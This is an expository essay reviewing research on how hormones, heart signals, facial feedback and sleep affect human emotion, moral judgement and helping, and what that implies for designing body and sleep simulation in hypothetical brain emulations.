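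Small samples can also miss rare but severe changes. If none of 19 patients has a drastic change of character, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. A patient's doctor may find that uncertainty tolerable, but a one-in-seven chance of a drastic change would be a reason not to create an emulation that will be copied thousands of times.

All of these patients had years of normal signals before they lost any, as an emulated adult would have, so in this respect they are a good comparison. They are a poor guide to a mind that grew up in software, which might never have learned what fear feels like in a body and so could not rely on the memory.

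These patients also provide little evidence about very long periods. The men Hohmann interviewed had been injured for at most 17 years, and an emulation running a thousand times faster than real time would pass that point within a week. Guadagni and colleagues found lower empathy scores in people with older injuries. Those scores might level off after a decade or keep falling for a century, and no patient lives long enough for researchers to find out which.

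## Experiments that change hormones or heart signals

Patients who lose a hormone or a nerve connection usually have other problems too, such as a tumour, chronic pain or a lost job, which could also affect their emotions. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by altering one signal in healthy people or animals and comparing the result with a control. If the volunteers don't know which treatment they are getting, a difference in their emotions probably comes from the signal.

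### Cortisol at the right dose and the wrong times

The experiment closest to an imperfect body simulation changed only the timing of a hormone. In *Ultradian rhythmicity of plasma cortisol is necessary*, Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues (2018) gave 15 healthy men the same daily amount of cortisol in three different patterns.

They first used the drug metyrapone to stop the men's bodies making cortisol, then replaced it with 20 milligrams a day of hydrocortisone, which is cortisol given as a medicine. A second report on the same trial, *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues, 2021), gives the exact schedules.

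| Pattern | Delivery | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses | A pump injected a dose under the skin every three hours: 4 mg each at 3, 6 and 9 a.m., 2.3 mg each at noon, 3 and 6 p.m., and 0.5 mg each at 9 p.m. and midnight | The daily cycle and the pulses within it |
| Smooth infusion | A pump ran continuously, at 2 mg an hour before breakfast, falling in steps to 0.1 mg an hour late in the evening | The daily cycle only |
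| Tablets | 10 mg on waking, 5 mg at lunch and 5 mg at dinner | Three long pulses, and very little cortisol overnight |

Each man went through all three patterns in random order, each for five days, with at least two weeks between them. He always took tablets and wore a pump, and one of the two contained a placebo. On the fifth morning he did a series of tests and had a brain scan.

In one test the men saw 250 faces for half a second each and named the expression. They recognised 4.9 percentage points fewer of the negative expressions with pulses than with the smooth infusion, and about 4 points fewer than with tablets, although the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067). They recognised positive expressions equally well in all three patterns. Healthy people who take antidepressants also recognise fewer negative expressions, and the researchers interpret the men's result as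 a sign that pulses help to regulate mood.

The men also watched a stream of letters and said whether each one matched the letter three places earlier. They were right 86% of the time with pulses, 79% with the smooth infusion and 81% with tablets. They reported more restless sleep during the smooth infusion. Their average mood was the same with both pumps but slightly more negative with tablets.

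The brain scans also differed, in that the right insula's response to faces rose and fell with the men's mood when they received pulses but not when they received the smooth infusion. *Transcriptional and cell type profiles of cortical brain regions*, a later analysis, compared the scans with maps of gene activity in the human brain. It found that the areas that responded differently without pulses were rich in the machinery of inhibitory signalling, which neurons use to quieten each other.

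The smooth infusion supplied the right total amount of cortisol with the right daily rise and fall, and lacked only the pulses. A hastily written body simulator might hold cortisol at its daytime average, which would be a cruder imitation than anything these men received.

### Why a correct average can be a wrong signal

Cells respond to cortisol through two types of receptor, one of which binds it much more tightly than the other. A simple formula gives the fraction of receptors that are occupied at a concentration *c*:

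*occupied fraction = c / (c + K)*

*K* is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, so a tightly binding receptor has a low *K*. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the average concentration is 10 units in two bodies. In one it stays at 10, and in the other it spends half the time at 2 and half at 18.

| Receptor | Steady at 10 | Trough, at 2 | Peak, at 18 | Average with pulses |
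|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight binding (*K* = 1) | 91% | 67% | 95% | 81% |
| Loose binding (*K* = 10) | 50% | 17% | 64% | 40% |

The steady level occupies more receptors on average than the pulses do, even though the total amount of hormone is the same. With pulses, the loosely binding receptors fill and empty several times a day, and the genes they control switch on and off in step. According to *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency*, this rapid switching off between pulses helps different tissues respond precisely. At a steady 10 units, some of these receptors would always be occupied, and the same genes would stay moderately active all day.

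Cortisol pulses might be easy to reproduce in an emulation. They arise because cortisol takes time to damp the pituitary's signal to the adrenal glands. A body simulator that calculated cortisol from the emulated pituitary's output, with a realistic delay, should produce pulses without anyone programming them. A simulator that looked up the average cortisol level for the time of day would not produce them.

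### How far the cortisol results hold up

All three patterns altered the men's own cortisol, so the trial can't show that the pulsed pattern restored normal behaviour. The pump delivered a pulse every three hours, while a healthy adrenal gland releases one roughly every hour.

Some results in the 2021 report favour the smooth infusion. In the morning, the men felt more vigorous and less tired, and concentrated better, on the smooth infusion than on pulses. Their mood then worsened over the day on the smooth infusion and improved on pulses, which may be why the daily averages were equal. Kalafatakis and colleagues call these analyses exploratory.

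The same group then tested pulses of hydrocortisone in people whose adrenal glands do not work. Russell, Kalafatakis and colleagues (2023), in *Ultradian hydrocortisone replacement alters neuronal processing, emotional ambiguity, affect and fatigue*, gave patients their usual daily dose through a pulsing pump for six weeks and as ordinary tablets for another six, and analysed 21 patients. The main outcome was the face test, and patients recognised 59.6% of negative expressions on both treatments. Working memory was no better on the pump, but patients reported better mood and less mental and physical fatigue.

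A later analysis of the same data found that patients on pulses recognised faint negative expressions better, whereas the healthy men on pulses had been worse at negative expressions overall. When sorting words such as "honest" and "hostile" into likable and dislikable traits, healthy men made slightly more mistakes on pulses, while patients made slightly fewer. Perhaps years of tablets had changed how the patients' brains responded. Some of these small differences may also be due to chance.

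Higher cortisol levels could also explain the better mood. Russell and colleagues measured cortisol in the blood of three patients and found 17% to 54% more on the pump than on tablets, although the dose was the same. But in an earlier trial, a continuous infusion without pulses did not improve how patients felt, which suggests that changing from tablets to a pump isn't enough by itself.

There is therefore reasonable evidence that timing affects mood and tiredness, but weak evidence for any particular effect on how people read faces.

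### Testosterone and the trouble with small studies

Many people believe testosterone makes men rash, selfish and insensitive. If it had all these effects within an hour, an emulation's personality would depend heavily on how its body simulator handled this one hormone.

An early experiment, at the time the largest on how testosterone affects behaviour, seemed to support part of the hormone's reputation. Bownds (2017) reported that 243 men received either testosterone or a placebo and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if five machines make five parts in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 parts? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. The men on testosterone scored lower, and the researchers concluded that the hormone makes people less likely to question their first thought.

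Knight, McShane and colleagues (2020) published three further experiments by other groups, which gave a less clear answer, in *Weak and Variable Effects of Exogenous Testosterone on Cognitive Reflection Test Performance*. In a reply, *Reflecting on the Evidence* (2020), the original researchers agreed that one experiment can't establish a fact, but pointed out that the new results were compatible with both their own conclusion and no effect. The two sides then ran a trial together. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* reports that a single dose made no significant difference to the scores of 1,000 men. Dolan (2026) writes in *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn't make men overconfident* that the hormone may even have made them a little less sure of their answers.

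Small studies had reported that testosterone made people worse at working out what others are thinking or feeling. Nadler, Camerer and colleagues (2019), in *Does testosterone impair men's cognitive empathy?*, found no such effect in two randomised trials (643 men in total, according to Medical News Today). *Testosterone administration does not alter the brain activity*, a scanning study of healthy young men, also found no change in the brain networks that support empathy.

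In the most relevant trial for values, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men aged 18 to 45 a nasal gel containing either testosterone or a placebo. The testosterone gel raises testosterone in the blood by 60% to 80%. Half an hour later, the men played several games for real money. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $10 to give a stranger. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Other tasks measured trust, competitiveness, willingness to take risks and donations to charity.

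Dreber and colleagues tested nine predictions, most of them based on earlier positive findings, and none held up. Men on testosterone gave strangers about 4 cents less in the dictator game and offered about 5 cents more in the ultimatum game, and both differences were well within chance. For the eight predictions about a direct effect, the trial gave strong evidence against effects larger than roughly 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations. (The 1,000 men may be the same ones who took the reflection test, since the dose, the method and several of the researchers match, so the two trials may not be independent.)

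The earlier positive studies in this field had between 24 and 118 participants. If an experimenter splits 24 people into two equal groups, the difference between the groups must reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, the experiment will usually find no significant difference. Any significant difference it does find will be more than eight times as large as the true effect, and may be in the wrong direction. One earlier study reported that testosterone made men's ultimatum offers less generous, while another reported that it made women's more generous.

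Hormone experiments are also expensive, so researchers tend to measure many things at once. They can then look for effects that appear only in some people, such as those with high baseline cortisol or a certain ratio of finger lengths. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Dreber and colleagues limited this risk by publishing their planned analyses before they looked at the data.

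The same caution applies to the cortisol trial, which tested 15 men on many outcomes. Comparing each man with himself makes a small trial more sensitive, but it doesn't reduce the risk of chance findings from testing many outcomes.

An older experiment suggests that people's beliefs about a hormone can matter as much as the hormone itself. Women who thought they had received testosterone made less generous offers, whether or not they had received it. Dreber and colleagues found weak evidence of the same pattern in men, with an effect about a fifth as large. An emulated woman would know that her hormones were simulated. If she expected this to make her cold, she might behave a little more coldly even if the simulation were perfect.

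The null results give engineers a rough tolerance. An error of 60% to 80% in testosterone that lasts an hour seems unlikely to change how generous or trusting a man is. This tolerance doesn't cover a level that never changes, or the complete loss of testosterone in men with prostate cancer, which does seem to raise their risk of depression.

### Slowing the heart with a drug

Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart by blocking some of the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (2013), Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues gave healthy volunteers either 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo, then presented them with moral dilemmas such as the runaway trolley problem.

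The drug lowered the volunteers' heart rate but did not change their reported mood. Those who took it were more likely to judge the harmful actions unacceptable, which is the reverse of what the well-known dual-process theory seems to predict. On that theory, which *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* summarises, an automatic emotional reaction leads people to reject pushing the stranger off the bridge, while slower reasoning leads them to conclude that five lives outweigh one. If a calmer body weakened the emotional reaction, people on propranolol should have become more willing to push.

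A person might need some arousal to override a rule against killing. But propranolol enters the brain and blocks receptors there as well as slowing the heart, so the experiment can't show that the slower heart contributed to the change. In an emulation, simulating the drug would mean changing both the brain model and the body simulator.

A newer pair of experiments, with 41 and 31 participants, used lorazepam, a sedative that dampens negative emotion by acting on the brain. *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* concludes that the drug changed what people would choose to do but not their judgement of whether the harm was wrong. This resembles the kind of change that would be hardest to spot in an emulation, in which a person keeps the same principles but acts on them differently.

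All these samples are small, and given the history of testosterone research, the results aren't reliable until a large study repeats them. If the propranolol result is real, though, the drug changed volunteers' moral judgement without changing their mood ratings, so asking an emulation only how it feels could miss a similar change.

### Speeding up the heart with light

A cleaner experiment on heart signals used mice. Hsueh and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, gave mice a gene that made their heart muscle produce a light-sensitive protein. Light shone from outside the body could then make the heart beat faster while the mouse moved freely. This avoids the problem with drugs, because the light acts on the heart and affects the brain only through the body.

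The faster heartbeat made the mice more anxious, but only in risky situations, as Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023) point out in *Cardiac optogenetics*. In one task, mice pressed a lever to get water, and in some trials they risked an electric shock. Mice with a racing heart became less willing to seek water when a shock was possible.

The researchers then silenced the posterior (rear) insula using a second light-sensitive protein and optical fibres in the brain. Mice with a racing heart and a silenced insula all completed the task, and after a shock they returned to the lever about as quickly as normal. Control mice, which got the same light but lacked the working protein in the insula, stayed timid. The heart therefore seems to have influenced the mice's behaviour through the insula.

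This fits interoceptive inference well. The mouse's brain appears to treat a fast heartbeat as evidence of danger only when danger is plausible. If an emulated woman's simulated heart raced at random, she might feel fine on her sofa, and an engineer who tested her in a quiet room would find nothing wrong. But she might become unreasonably cautious whenever she faced a real risk, such as a difficult conversation or an investment.

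The result also helps explain why patients with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions after losing much of the sensation from their bodies. Losing a signal may do less harm than receiving a false one. The comparison is imperfect, since the patients had years to adapt and still had a working vagus nerve, and the experiment was done in mice. But it supports the suggestion that engineers who can't simulate a heart properly should, if they can, make the brain ignore the heart's signals rather than feed it invented values.

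### The feedback from a smile

The face also sends signals to the brain, and the idea that smiling makes people happier goes back to Darwin and William James. In an experiment by the psychologist Fritz Strack and colleagues, people held a pen either between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen between their teeth rated cartoons as funnier.

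Seventeen laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,894 people. *Kinds of Replication* reports that the two groups' ratings differed by an average of 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Strack disputed the conclusion. *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception* notes that a more recent meta-analysis supports the general idea of facial feedback despite this failed test.

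The effect probably depends on the task. In *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, people with a pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively, but the pen did not change their ratings of neutral or angry ones. This result doesn't help explain why locked-in patients struggled with negative expressions, because a pen between the teeth does not stop anyone from frowning.

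At least for amusement, the effect of a forced smile is too small to notice in a single person. An emulation with a stiff face would find cartoons 0.03 points less funny, but it would lose far more because other people couldn't read its expressions.

### Counting heartbeats

Many studies of the body and emotion don't alter a signal at all. They measure how well people sense their own heartbeat and then check whether the people who do it well also have stronger or better-regulated emotions. The usual measure is the heartbeat counting task. Volunteers sit still and count their heartbeats for, say, 45 seconds, without taking their pulse, while a machine records the true number. *Interoception and stress* gives the formula:

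*score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats*

A perfect count scores 1, but people can score well without feeling their heartbeat. For example, suppose a woman's heart beats 64 times a minute, so the machine records 48 beats in 45 seconds. She feels none of them, but she believes her pulse is about 72 and is good at judging time, so she reports 54 beats and scores 0.88.

People score differently on heartbeat-counting tests if the experimenter tells them to count only the beats they are sure of. *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* concludes that counting depends heavily on people's beliefs about their heart rate and on their general ability to count and estimate.

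In the main alternative to the counting task, people hear tones and judge whether they coincide with their heartbeat. Beliefs about one's pulse don't help, but most people perform close to chance, and combining a sound with an inner sensation may be a separate skill from sensing the heartbeat. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* argues that the most common version is a poor test too. *The Role of the Skin in Interoception* notes that scores on the counting and tone tasks are unrelated, so at least one of the tasks can't be measuring what it is meant to. Researchers are developing replacements, but *The Electrocardiogram‐Based Phase Adjustment Task (PAT‐ECG)*, which introduces one, says that the size and consistency of the links between heartbeat perception and emotion are still under debate.

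So a correlation between heartbeat awareness and strong feelings, like the one in people with spinal injuries, is hard to interpret. The counting task would be particularly misleading for an emulation. If the simulated heart ran normally but its signals never reached the brain, the emulated woman could still score well by remembering her old pulse. A better test would be to change her simulated heart rate without telling her and see whether her count changed too.

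### What a few hours or weeks can show

Short experiments are good at showing that a signal affects emotion, since the experimenter controls the signal. With a large enough sample, they can also show that an effect is too small to worry about. But they can't show whether an effect would last. In the cortisol trial in patients, for example, one day of data would have made pulses look harmful. On the first day of treatment, patients rated their positive mood 1.7 points lower on pulses than on tablets, but in the final week they rated it 4.6 points higher. They also slept worse on the pump at first, but the difference had gone by the sixth week.

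Effects can grow over time as well as fade. Russell and colleagues suggest that six weeks may be too short for the brain to remodel itself, and cite evidence that long-term use of hormone tablets is associated with brain volumes about 4% smaller. A person's habits and relationships would take even longer to change.

Some longer trials measured cognition instead. *Age-Related Male Hypogonadism and Cognitive Impairment in the Elderly* lists two that compared testosterone with a placebo. The first followed 788 men over 65 with low testosterone for a year, and the second followed about 300 men over 60 for three years. The hormone made no difference to their memory, attention or verbal fluency. These results are mildly reassuring about thinking, but the tests would not detect a change such as a man becoming impatient with his wife. The closest thing to a longer trial of values gave 200 postmenopausal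 women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. Dreber and colleagues report that it found no effect on economic preferences, though it was too small to rule out modest effects.

A proper experiment on personality would be very hard to run. Researchers would need nearly 200 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations in a Big Five trait against the ordinary drift in people's scores over a decade. They would also have to keep one group on a faulty hormone pattern for years, which no ethics committee would allow in healthy volunteers.

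## Sleep deprivation experiments

Ethics committees let researchers keep healthy volunteers awake for a night or two, and in the twentieth century some people stayed awake under observation for more than a week. There is therefore much more experimental research on sleep loss than on faulty heartbeats or unchanging hormone levels.

An emulation might lose sleep because its programmers left out the chemistry that makes people tired, because its owners didn't want to pay for eight idle hours in every 24, or because its brain model never entered deep sleep. How much each of these would change a person depends on what sleep does.

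### What sleep does for the brain

According to *The Role of Sleep and the Effects of Sleep Loss*, meta-analyses covering five decades of research show that people learn less when they miss sleep beforehand and forget more when they miss it afterwards. Researchers know less about how sleeping slightly too little for months or years affects memory.

Sleep may also rebalance synapses, the connections between neurons. Learning strengthens synapses, and stronger synapses use more energy and space. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that deep sleep broadly weakens synapses while roughly preserving the differences between them, and that this leaves the brain ready to learn the next day. Others dispute this, partly because some synapses seem to grow stronger during sleep.

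Sleep also clears adenosine, which relieves the pressure to sleep. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) describes how researchers learned to measure this pressure from the slow electrical waves of deep sleep. These waves are stronger after sleep deprivation. They are strongest at the start of the night and then fade, exponentially in humans.

### The two-process model

Borbély's model, which he published in 1982, combines this pressure with the brain's daily clock. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, give the equations. On a scale from 0 to 1, sleep pressure *H* changes over *t* hours as follows, starting from *H₀*:

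*Awake: H(t) = 1 − (1 − H₀) e^(−t/18.2)*

*Asleep: H(t) = H₀ e^(−t/4.2)*

A person falls asleep when the pressure reaches an upper threshold and wakes when it drops to a lower one. The clock moves both thresholds up and down during the day:

*upper = 0.67 + 0.12 C(t)* and *lower = 0.17 + 0.12 C(t)*

*C(t)* swings between −1 and 1 every 24 hours and is highest when the clock most strongly favours being awake. Suppose a woman wakes with a pressure of 0.17. Ignoring the clock, the equations give these values:

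| Hours awake | Sleep pressure | Hours of sleep needed to get back to 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.66 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 7.4 |

After 16 hours awake, her sleep pressure is within the range of the upper threshold (0.55 to 0.79), so she falls asleep when the clock lowers the threshold to meet it. After about 25 hours, the pressure is above the threshold at every time of day, and she can stay awake only with what Skeldon and Dijk call wake effort, extra input to the neurons that promote waking.

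The last column shows a weakness of the model. It predicts that she would need little more than an hour of extra sleep after an extra 24 hours awake, and only one ordinary night even after 100 hours awake. But volunteers who stayed awake for about 100 hours needed around 50 hours of sleep to recover. They would have had some of that sleep anyway, but not enough to explain the gap. Sleep must repair something that *H* doesn't measure, or the constants must be wrong for long periods awake.

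The constants are uncertain. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* traces the values of 18.2 and 4.2 hours to a study of eight people. Skeldon and Dijk note that a related model produces similar sleep patterns with time constants of about 45 hours, which may be better suited to sleep deprivation. Nobody has found anything in the brain that corresponds to the height of the thresholds.

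A related model describes two groups of neurons, one that promotes waking and one that promotes sleep. Each group inhibits the other, so the brain switches quickly between waking and sleep. Sleep pressure and the circadian clock trigger the change. A brain scan would copy these neurons, but programmers would have to simulate the sleep pressure that acts on them.

Small errors in the simulation could produce odd sleep patterns. Without the circadian clock, the standard constants give a cycle of 16.8 hours awake and 5.8 hours asleep, so an emulated woman's bedtime would move about an hour and a half earlier every day. If the thresholds for falling asleep and waking were too close together, she would sleep several times a day. Either pattern might be harmless in itself, but she would sleep at different times from everyone she knew.

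### Emotions after lost sleep

In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *The human emotional brain without sleep* (2007), Yoo, Walker and colleagues scanned the brains of sleep-deprived and rested volunteers as they looked at pictures. The pictures began with neutral objects, such as spoons and baskets, and became steadily more unpleasant, including attacking sharks and vipers. Live Science's *Emotions Run Amok in Sleep-Deprived Brains* quotes Walker as saying that the emotional centres of the sleep-deprived brains were over 60% more reactive to the negative pictures.

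The extra activity was in the amygdala, a region that responds to threats. Its connection with the prefrontal cortex, which normally restrains it, was weaker. Walker told Medical Xpress (2007) that the brain seemed to have "reverted back to more primitive patterns of activity". The 60% is a difference in brain activity, not in how upset people felt. The experiment compared sleepless people with rested ones, so it can't show how soon the amygdala calms down after a good night's sleep.

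The best source on people's own reports of their feelings is *Sleep loss and emotion* (Palmer, Bower and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 154 experiments from more than fifty years of research. The 5,717 participants were healthy, and their average age was about 24. Some experimenters kept people awake for between 18 and 110 hours, some shortened their sleep, and others woke them repeatedly. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects that could be due to chance.

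| Outcome | No sleep | Shortened sleep | Interrupted sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | −0.86 | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| Negative mood | +0.37 | +0.20 | +0.10* |
| Anxiety symptoms | +0.63 | +0.57 | no experiments |
| Depressive symptoms | +0.44* | +0.46 | no experiments |
| Intensity of feelings about emotional pictures or events | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.36 |

Sleep loss seems to reduce positive mood more than it increases negative mood. Positive mood had already fallen after 18 hours awake, and it didn't fall reliably further as people stayed up longer. Negative mood kept increasing until about 60 hours.

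Part of the fall in positive mood is probably tiredness. One common questionnaire measures positive mood with words such as "lively" and "active", and sleepless people scored 1.14 standard deviations lower on it, compared with 0.76 on other questionnaires. Volunteers also always know they have missed a night's sleep, so some may report the bad mood they expect to have. But when Palmer and colleagues corrected for experiments that may have gone unpublished, positive mood still fell by 0.78 standard deviations after a night without sleep.

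The last row of the table appears to contradict the brain scans, since the amygdala reacted more strongly while people said they felt less. The evidence for weaker feelings is limited, and the figure for total deprivation comes from only two studies. But both findings could be right if a tired brain can react strongly to a threat without the person feeling much emotion. Engineers who read an emulation's amygdala activity directly might conclude that she was overreacting when she felt little emotion.

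The stage of sleep lost may matter too. People who mainly lost dreaming sleep rated emotional material as more unpleasant (by 0.35 standard deviations), while those who mainly lost deep sleep showed no clear change (0.09). An emulation that slept eight hours a night but never dreamed might therefore look well rested and still find life more unpleasant than before.

Palmer and colleagues left out emotion regulation because they thought there were too few good studies of it, but an earlier meta-analysis by Tomaso and colleagues, *The effect of sleep deprivation and restriction on mood*, included it. Shortened sleep made people somewhat worse at helpful strategies for managing their emotions (by 0.32 standard deviations) and had no clear effect on unhelpful ones. All the studies of helpful strategies were done on young people, so the result may not apply to an emulation of a middle-aged person.

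Sleep loss also harms people's dealings with others. *The new science of sleep* reports that people who are short of sleep misread other people's emotions. Ben Simon and Walker (2018), in *Sleep loss causes social withdrawal and loneliness*, found that sleep loss makes people withdraw and feel lonely, and that others can perceive this and then feel lonelier themselves. An emulated person who slept badly could lose friends this way, and correcting her sleep would not restore the friendships.

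### Days without sleep

Researchers now consider it unethical to keep people awake for more than 48 hours. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens after that by reviewing 21 studies, many of them old, in which a total of 760 people stayed awake for 24 hours to 11 days.

The symptoms appeared in much the same order in most studies. During the second day, people became anxious and irritable, saw objects change size or shape, lost track of time and felt detached from themselves. Between 48 and 90 hours, they had complex hallucinations and disordered thoughts. Delusions began after about 72 hours. At first people doubted the strange things they saw, but later they accepted them as real. Around the fifth day, many deteriorated suddenly into a state resembling acute psychosis, with lasting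 hallucinations, firmly held delusions and aggression.

Some individual cases bear directly on personal identity. One participant suspected he might be somebody else and asked his friends, who told him he was himself. Another became convinced that his fellow volunteers planned to stab him with a penknife. In one experiment, all 12 participants hallucinated the same hat.

People differed in how badly sleeplessness affected them. In the largest study, only 11% of 350 soldiers had hallucinations or other perceptual changes during 112 hours awake, while in several small studies everyone did. The soldiers may have been unusually tough, or the researchers may have asked them fewer questions, since the early studies seldom used standard rating scales. Stress probably also contributed to the symptoms, because staying awake for days in a laboratory is unpleasant in ways other than the loss of sleep.

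Most people recovered, and they usually needed to sleep for about half as long as they had been awake. One volunteer seemed normal after a single night's sleep, while others took several days. A few remained confused, low, manic or deluded for days or weeks, and two of them turned out to have a history of mental illness. Waters and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many studies reported full recovery, so the exact proportion is unclear. The follow-ups did not include detailed psychological tests, so they could have missed subtle changes in character.

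If an emulation needed sleep as humans do but could not get it, and ran a thousand times faster than real time, it would reach its fifth day without sleep in about seven minutes, possibly before its operators noticed a problem.

### Moral judgement and willingness to help

*The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007) reports an experiment at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research in which Killgore and colleagues asked 26 healthy adults to judge possible solutions to dilemmas, first when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Without sleep, the participants took longer over emotionally charged moral dilemmas, but not over less emotional ones or questions with no moral content. The researchers concluded that sleep loss makes it harder to combine emotion and reasoning.

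Some people also became more willing to accept solutions that went against their own moral beliefs, and others became less willing. Those who scored higher on a test of emotional intelligence changed less. The study had only 26 people, so this last result needs the same caution as the small testosterone studies. The volunteers answered the dilemmas only before and after losing sleep, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly their judgement recovered.

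Shorter or milder sleep loss also seems to affect moral reasoning. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* found that people relied somewhat less on moral principles, and more on existing rules, when they worked at night. It compares this with a larger drop in reliance on principles among military cadets who had slept two and a half hours a night for five days. The cadets who reasoned best when rested declined the most, but this may be partly because people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average when tested again.

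Evidence on actual behaviour is scarcer. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night, but notes that few studies have looked at ethical decisions. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, 60 students judged moral dilemmas twice in one day. Their judgements were harsher the second time, and the nature of their dreaming sleep during a nap was related to how unpleasant they found some of the dilemmas. Neither the passing of time nor the nap changed what they would choose to do, though missing a nap is a much smaller loss of sleep than staying awake for 53 hours.

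The most thorough work related to values is on helping. Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, gave 24 people a questionnaire about their willingness to help others, once after a night's sleep and once after a night without sleep. Among the 23 people they analysed, the average score fell from 3.88 when rested to 3.59 when sleep-deprived, and 78% became less willing to help. The drop was roughly half the standard deviation of their rested scores. They became less willing to help both friends and strangers, and changes in their mood didn't explain this.

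In the scanner, a network of brain regions that people use to think about others' minds was less active after the sleepless night. The more a person's activity in this network fell, the more their willingness to help tended to fall.

Ben Simon and colleagues then followed 136 people through four days of ordinary life. People were less willing to help after nights when they spent more of their time in bed awake, but the number of hours they slept made no clear difference.

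Their last study looked at more than three million charitable donations in the United States between 2001 and 2016. Donations were about 10% smaller in the week after the clocks went forward, when people lose an hour of sleep. There was no such drop in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks, or anywhere when the clocks went back in autumn. This is the only one of the three studies that measured what people actually gave. But it didn't measure their sleep, and the finding that hours of sleep didn't matter in daily life makes the lost hour a less convincing explanation.

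These effects seem to pass quickly. Willingness to help varied from day to day with the quality of the previous night's sleep, and donations were back to normal the week after the drop. An emulation whose sleep was only interrupted now and then might recover in the same way, but one that never slept properly would not get the better night's sleep that recovery seems to depend on.

### Years of poor sleep

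Permanent effects of poor sleep on a person are much harder to study, because researchers can't assign volunteers to ten years of insomnia, so they follow people who already sleep badly. Scientific American's *Why Just One Sleepless Night Makes People Emotionally Fragile* reports that people with insomnia are at least twice as likely as good sleepers to develop depression or anxiety later in life. In one study of 1,500 people, chronic sleeplessness was associated with a threefold greater increase in new cases of depression a year later and a twofold greater increase in new cases of anxiety. Waters and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 16,000 people in which those with sleep difficulties had hallucinations two to four times as often.

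Depression and anxiety are illnesses, not personality traits, but a person who is often anxious and low for years will score higher on neuroticism. These studies are therefore indirect evidence about personality traits, and they provide no evidence about agreeableness or conscientiousness.

They also can't show which came first. A person who worries easily lies awake more, and the early stages of depression disturb sleep before anyone diagnoses it. Pain, shift work and money problems can cause both bad sleep and bad moods. The experiments make a causal effect plausible, because a single sleepless night raises anxiety and lowers mood in healthy people. But half of the shortened-sleep measurements in Palmer and colleagues' analysis came after two nights or fewer, and the longest after 42. Nobody has shown that these short-term effects become a lasting trait when the sleep loss is repeated for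 years.

### Three designs for sleep in an emulation

Engineers could treat sleep in three main ways. They could simulate all of it. They could remove tiredness and keep the synapses in balance by some other method, but lose the consolidation of memories. Or they could simulate none of it and let the synapses change without rebalancing.

If the brain model and its chemistry were good enough, an emulated woman would grow tired, pass through the stages of sleep and wake refreshed. The deprivation experiments would apply to her only if somebody kept her awake, but then they would apply almost directly, because her sleep pressure would rise and her memories would go unconsolidated, just as in a volunteer. Her owners would have a financial reason to keep her awake, since she would otherwise spend about a third of her subjective life asleep. Pausing her overnight would not help, because her brain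 state would not change and she would restart as tired as when she stopped.

Programmers might make an emulated woman tireless by holding her simulated adenosine at its morning level. In the two-process model, her sleep pressure would then stay at 0.17 and never reach the upper threshold, which triggers sleep. To stop her synapses from growing stronger indefinitely, the programmers might scale them all back once a day. She would probably keep her energy and some of the good mood that sleepless people lose. But she would lack the processing that fixes the day's experiences in memory, so she might forget a promise she made last month while still remembering older events, such as her wedding, perfectly.

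Sleep deprivation experiments are a poor guide to how an emulation that neither sleeps nor gets tired would behave. Volunteers who miss sleep become tired and lose memory consolidation at the same time, so no one can tell how much of their bad temper comes from each. If most of it comes from sleep pressure, a tireless emulation could be cheerful but forgetful. She could instead become gradually more unhappy, without ever feeling tired, if the bad temper comes from losing dreaming sleep. The closest human comparison is someone who gets through a sleepless night on coffee, whose caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, but that lasts for hours, while an emulation could go without sleep for years.

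Poor memory consolidation could also affect an emulated person's values, although no experiment has tested this. People change their minds about what matters partly by remembering how their choices turned out. If she forgot most of what happened afterward, she would have little reason to revise the values she had when she was scanned. Others might admire her constancy, but she might also keep repeating the same mistakes with the same people.

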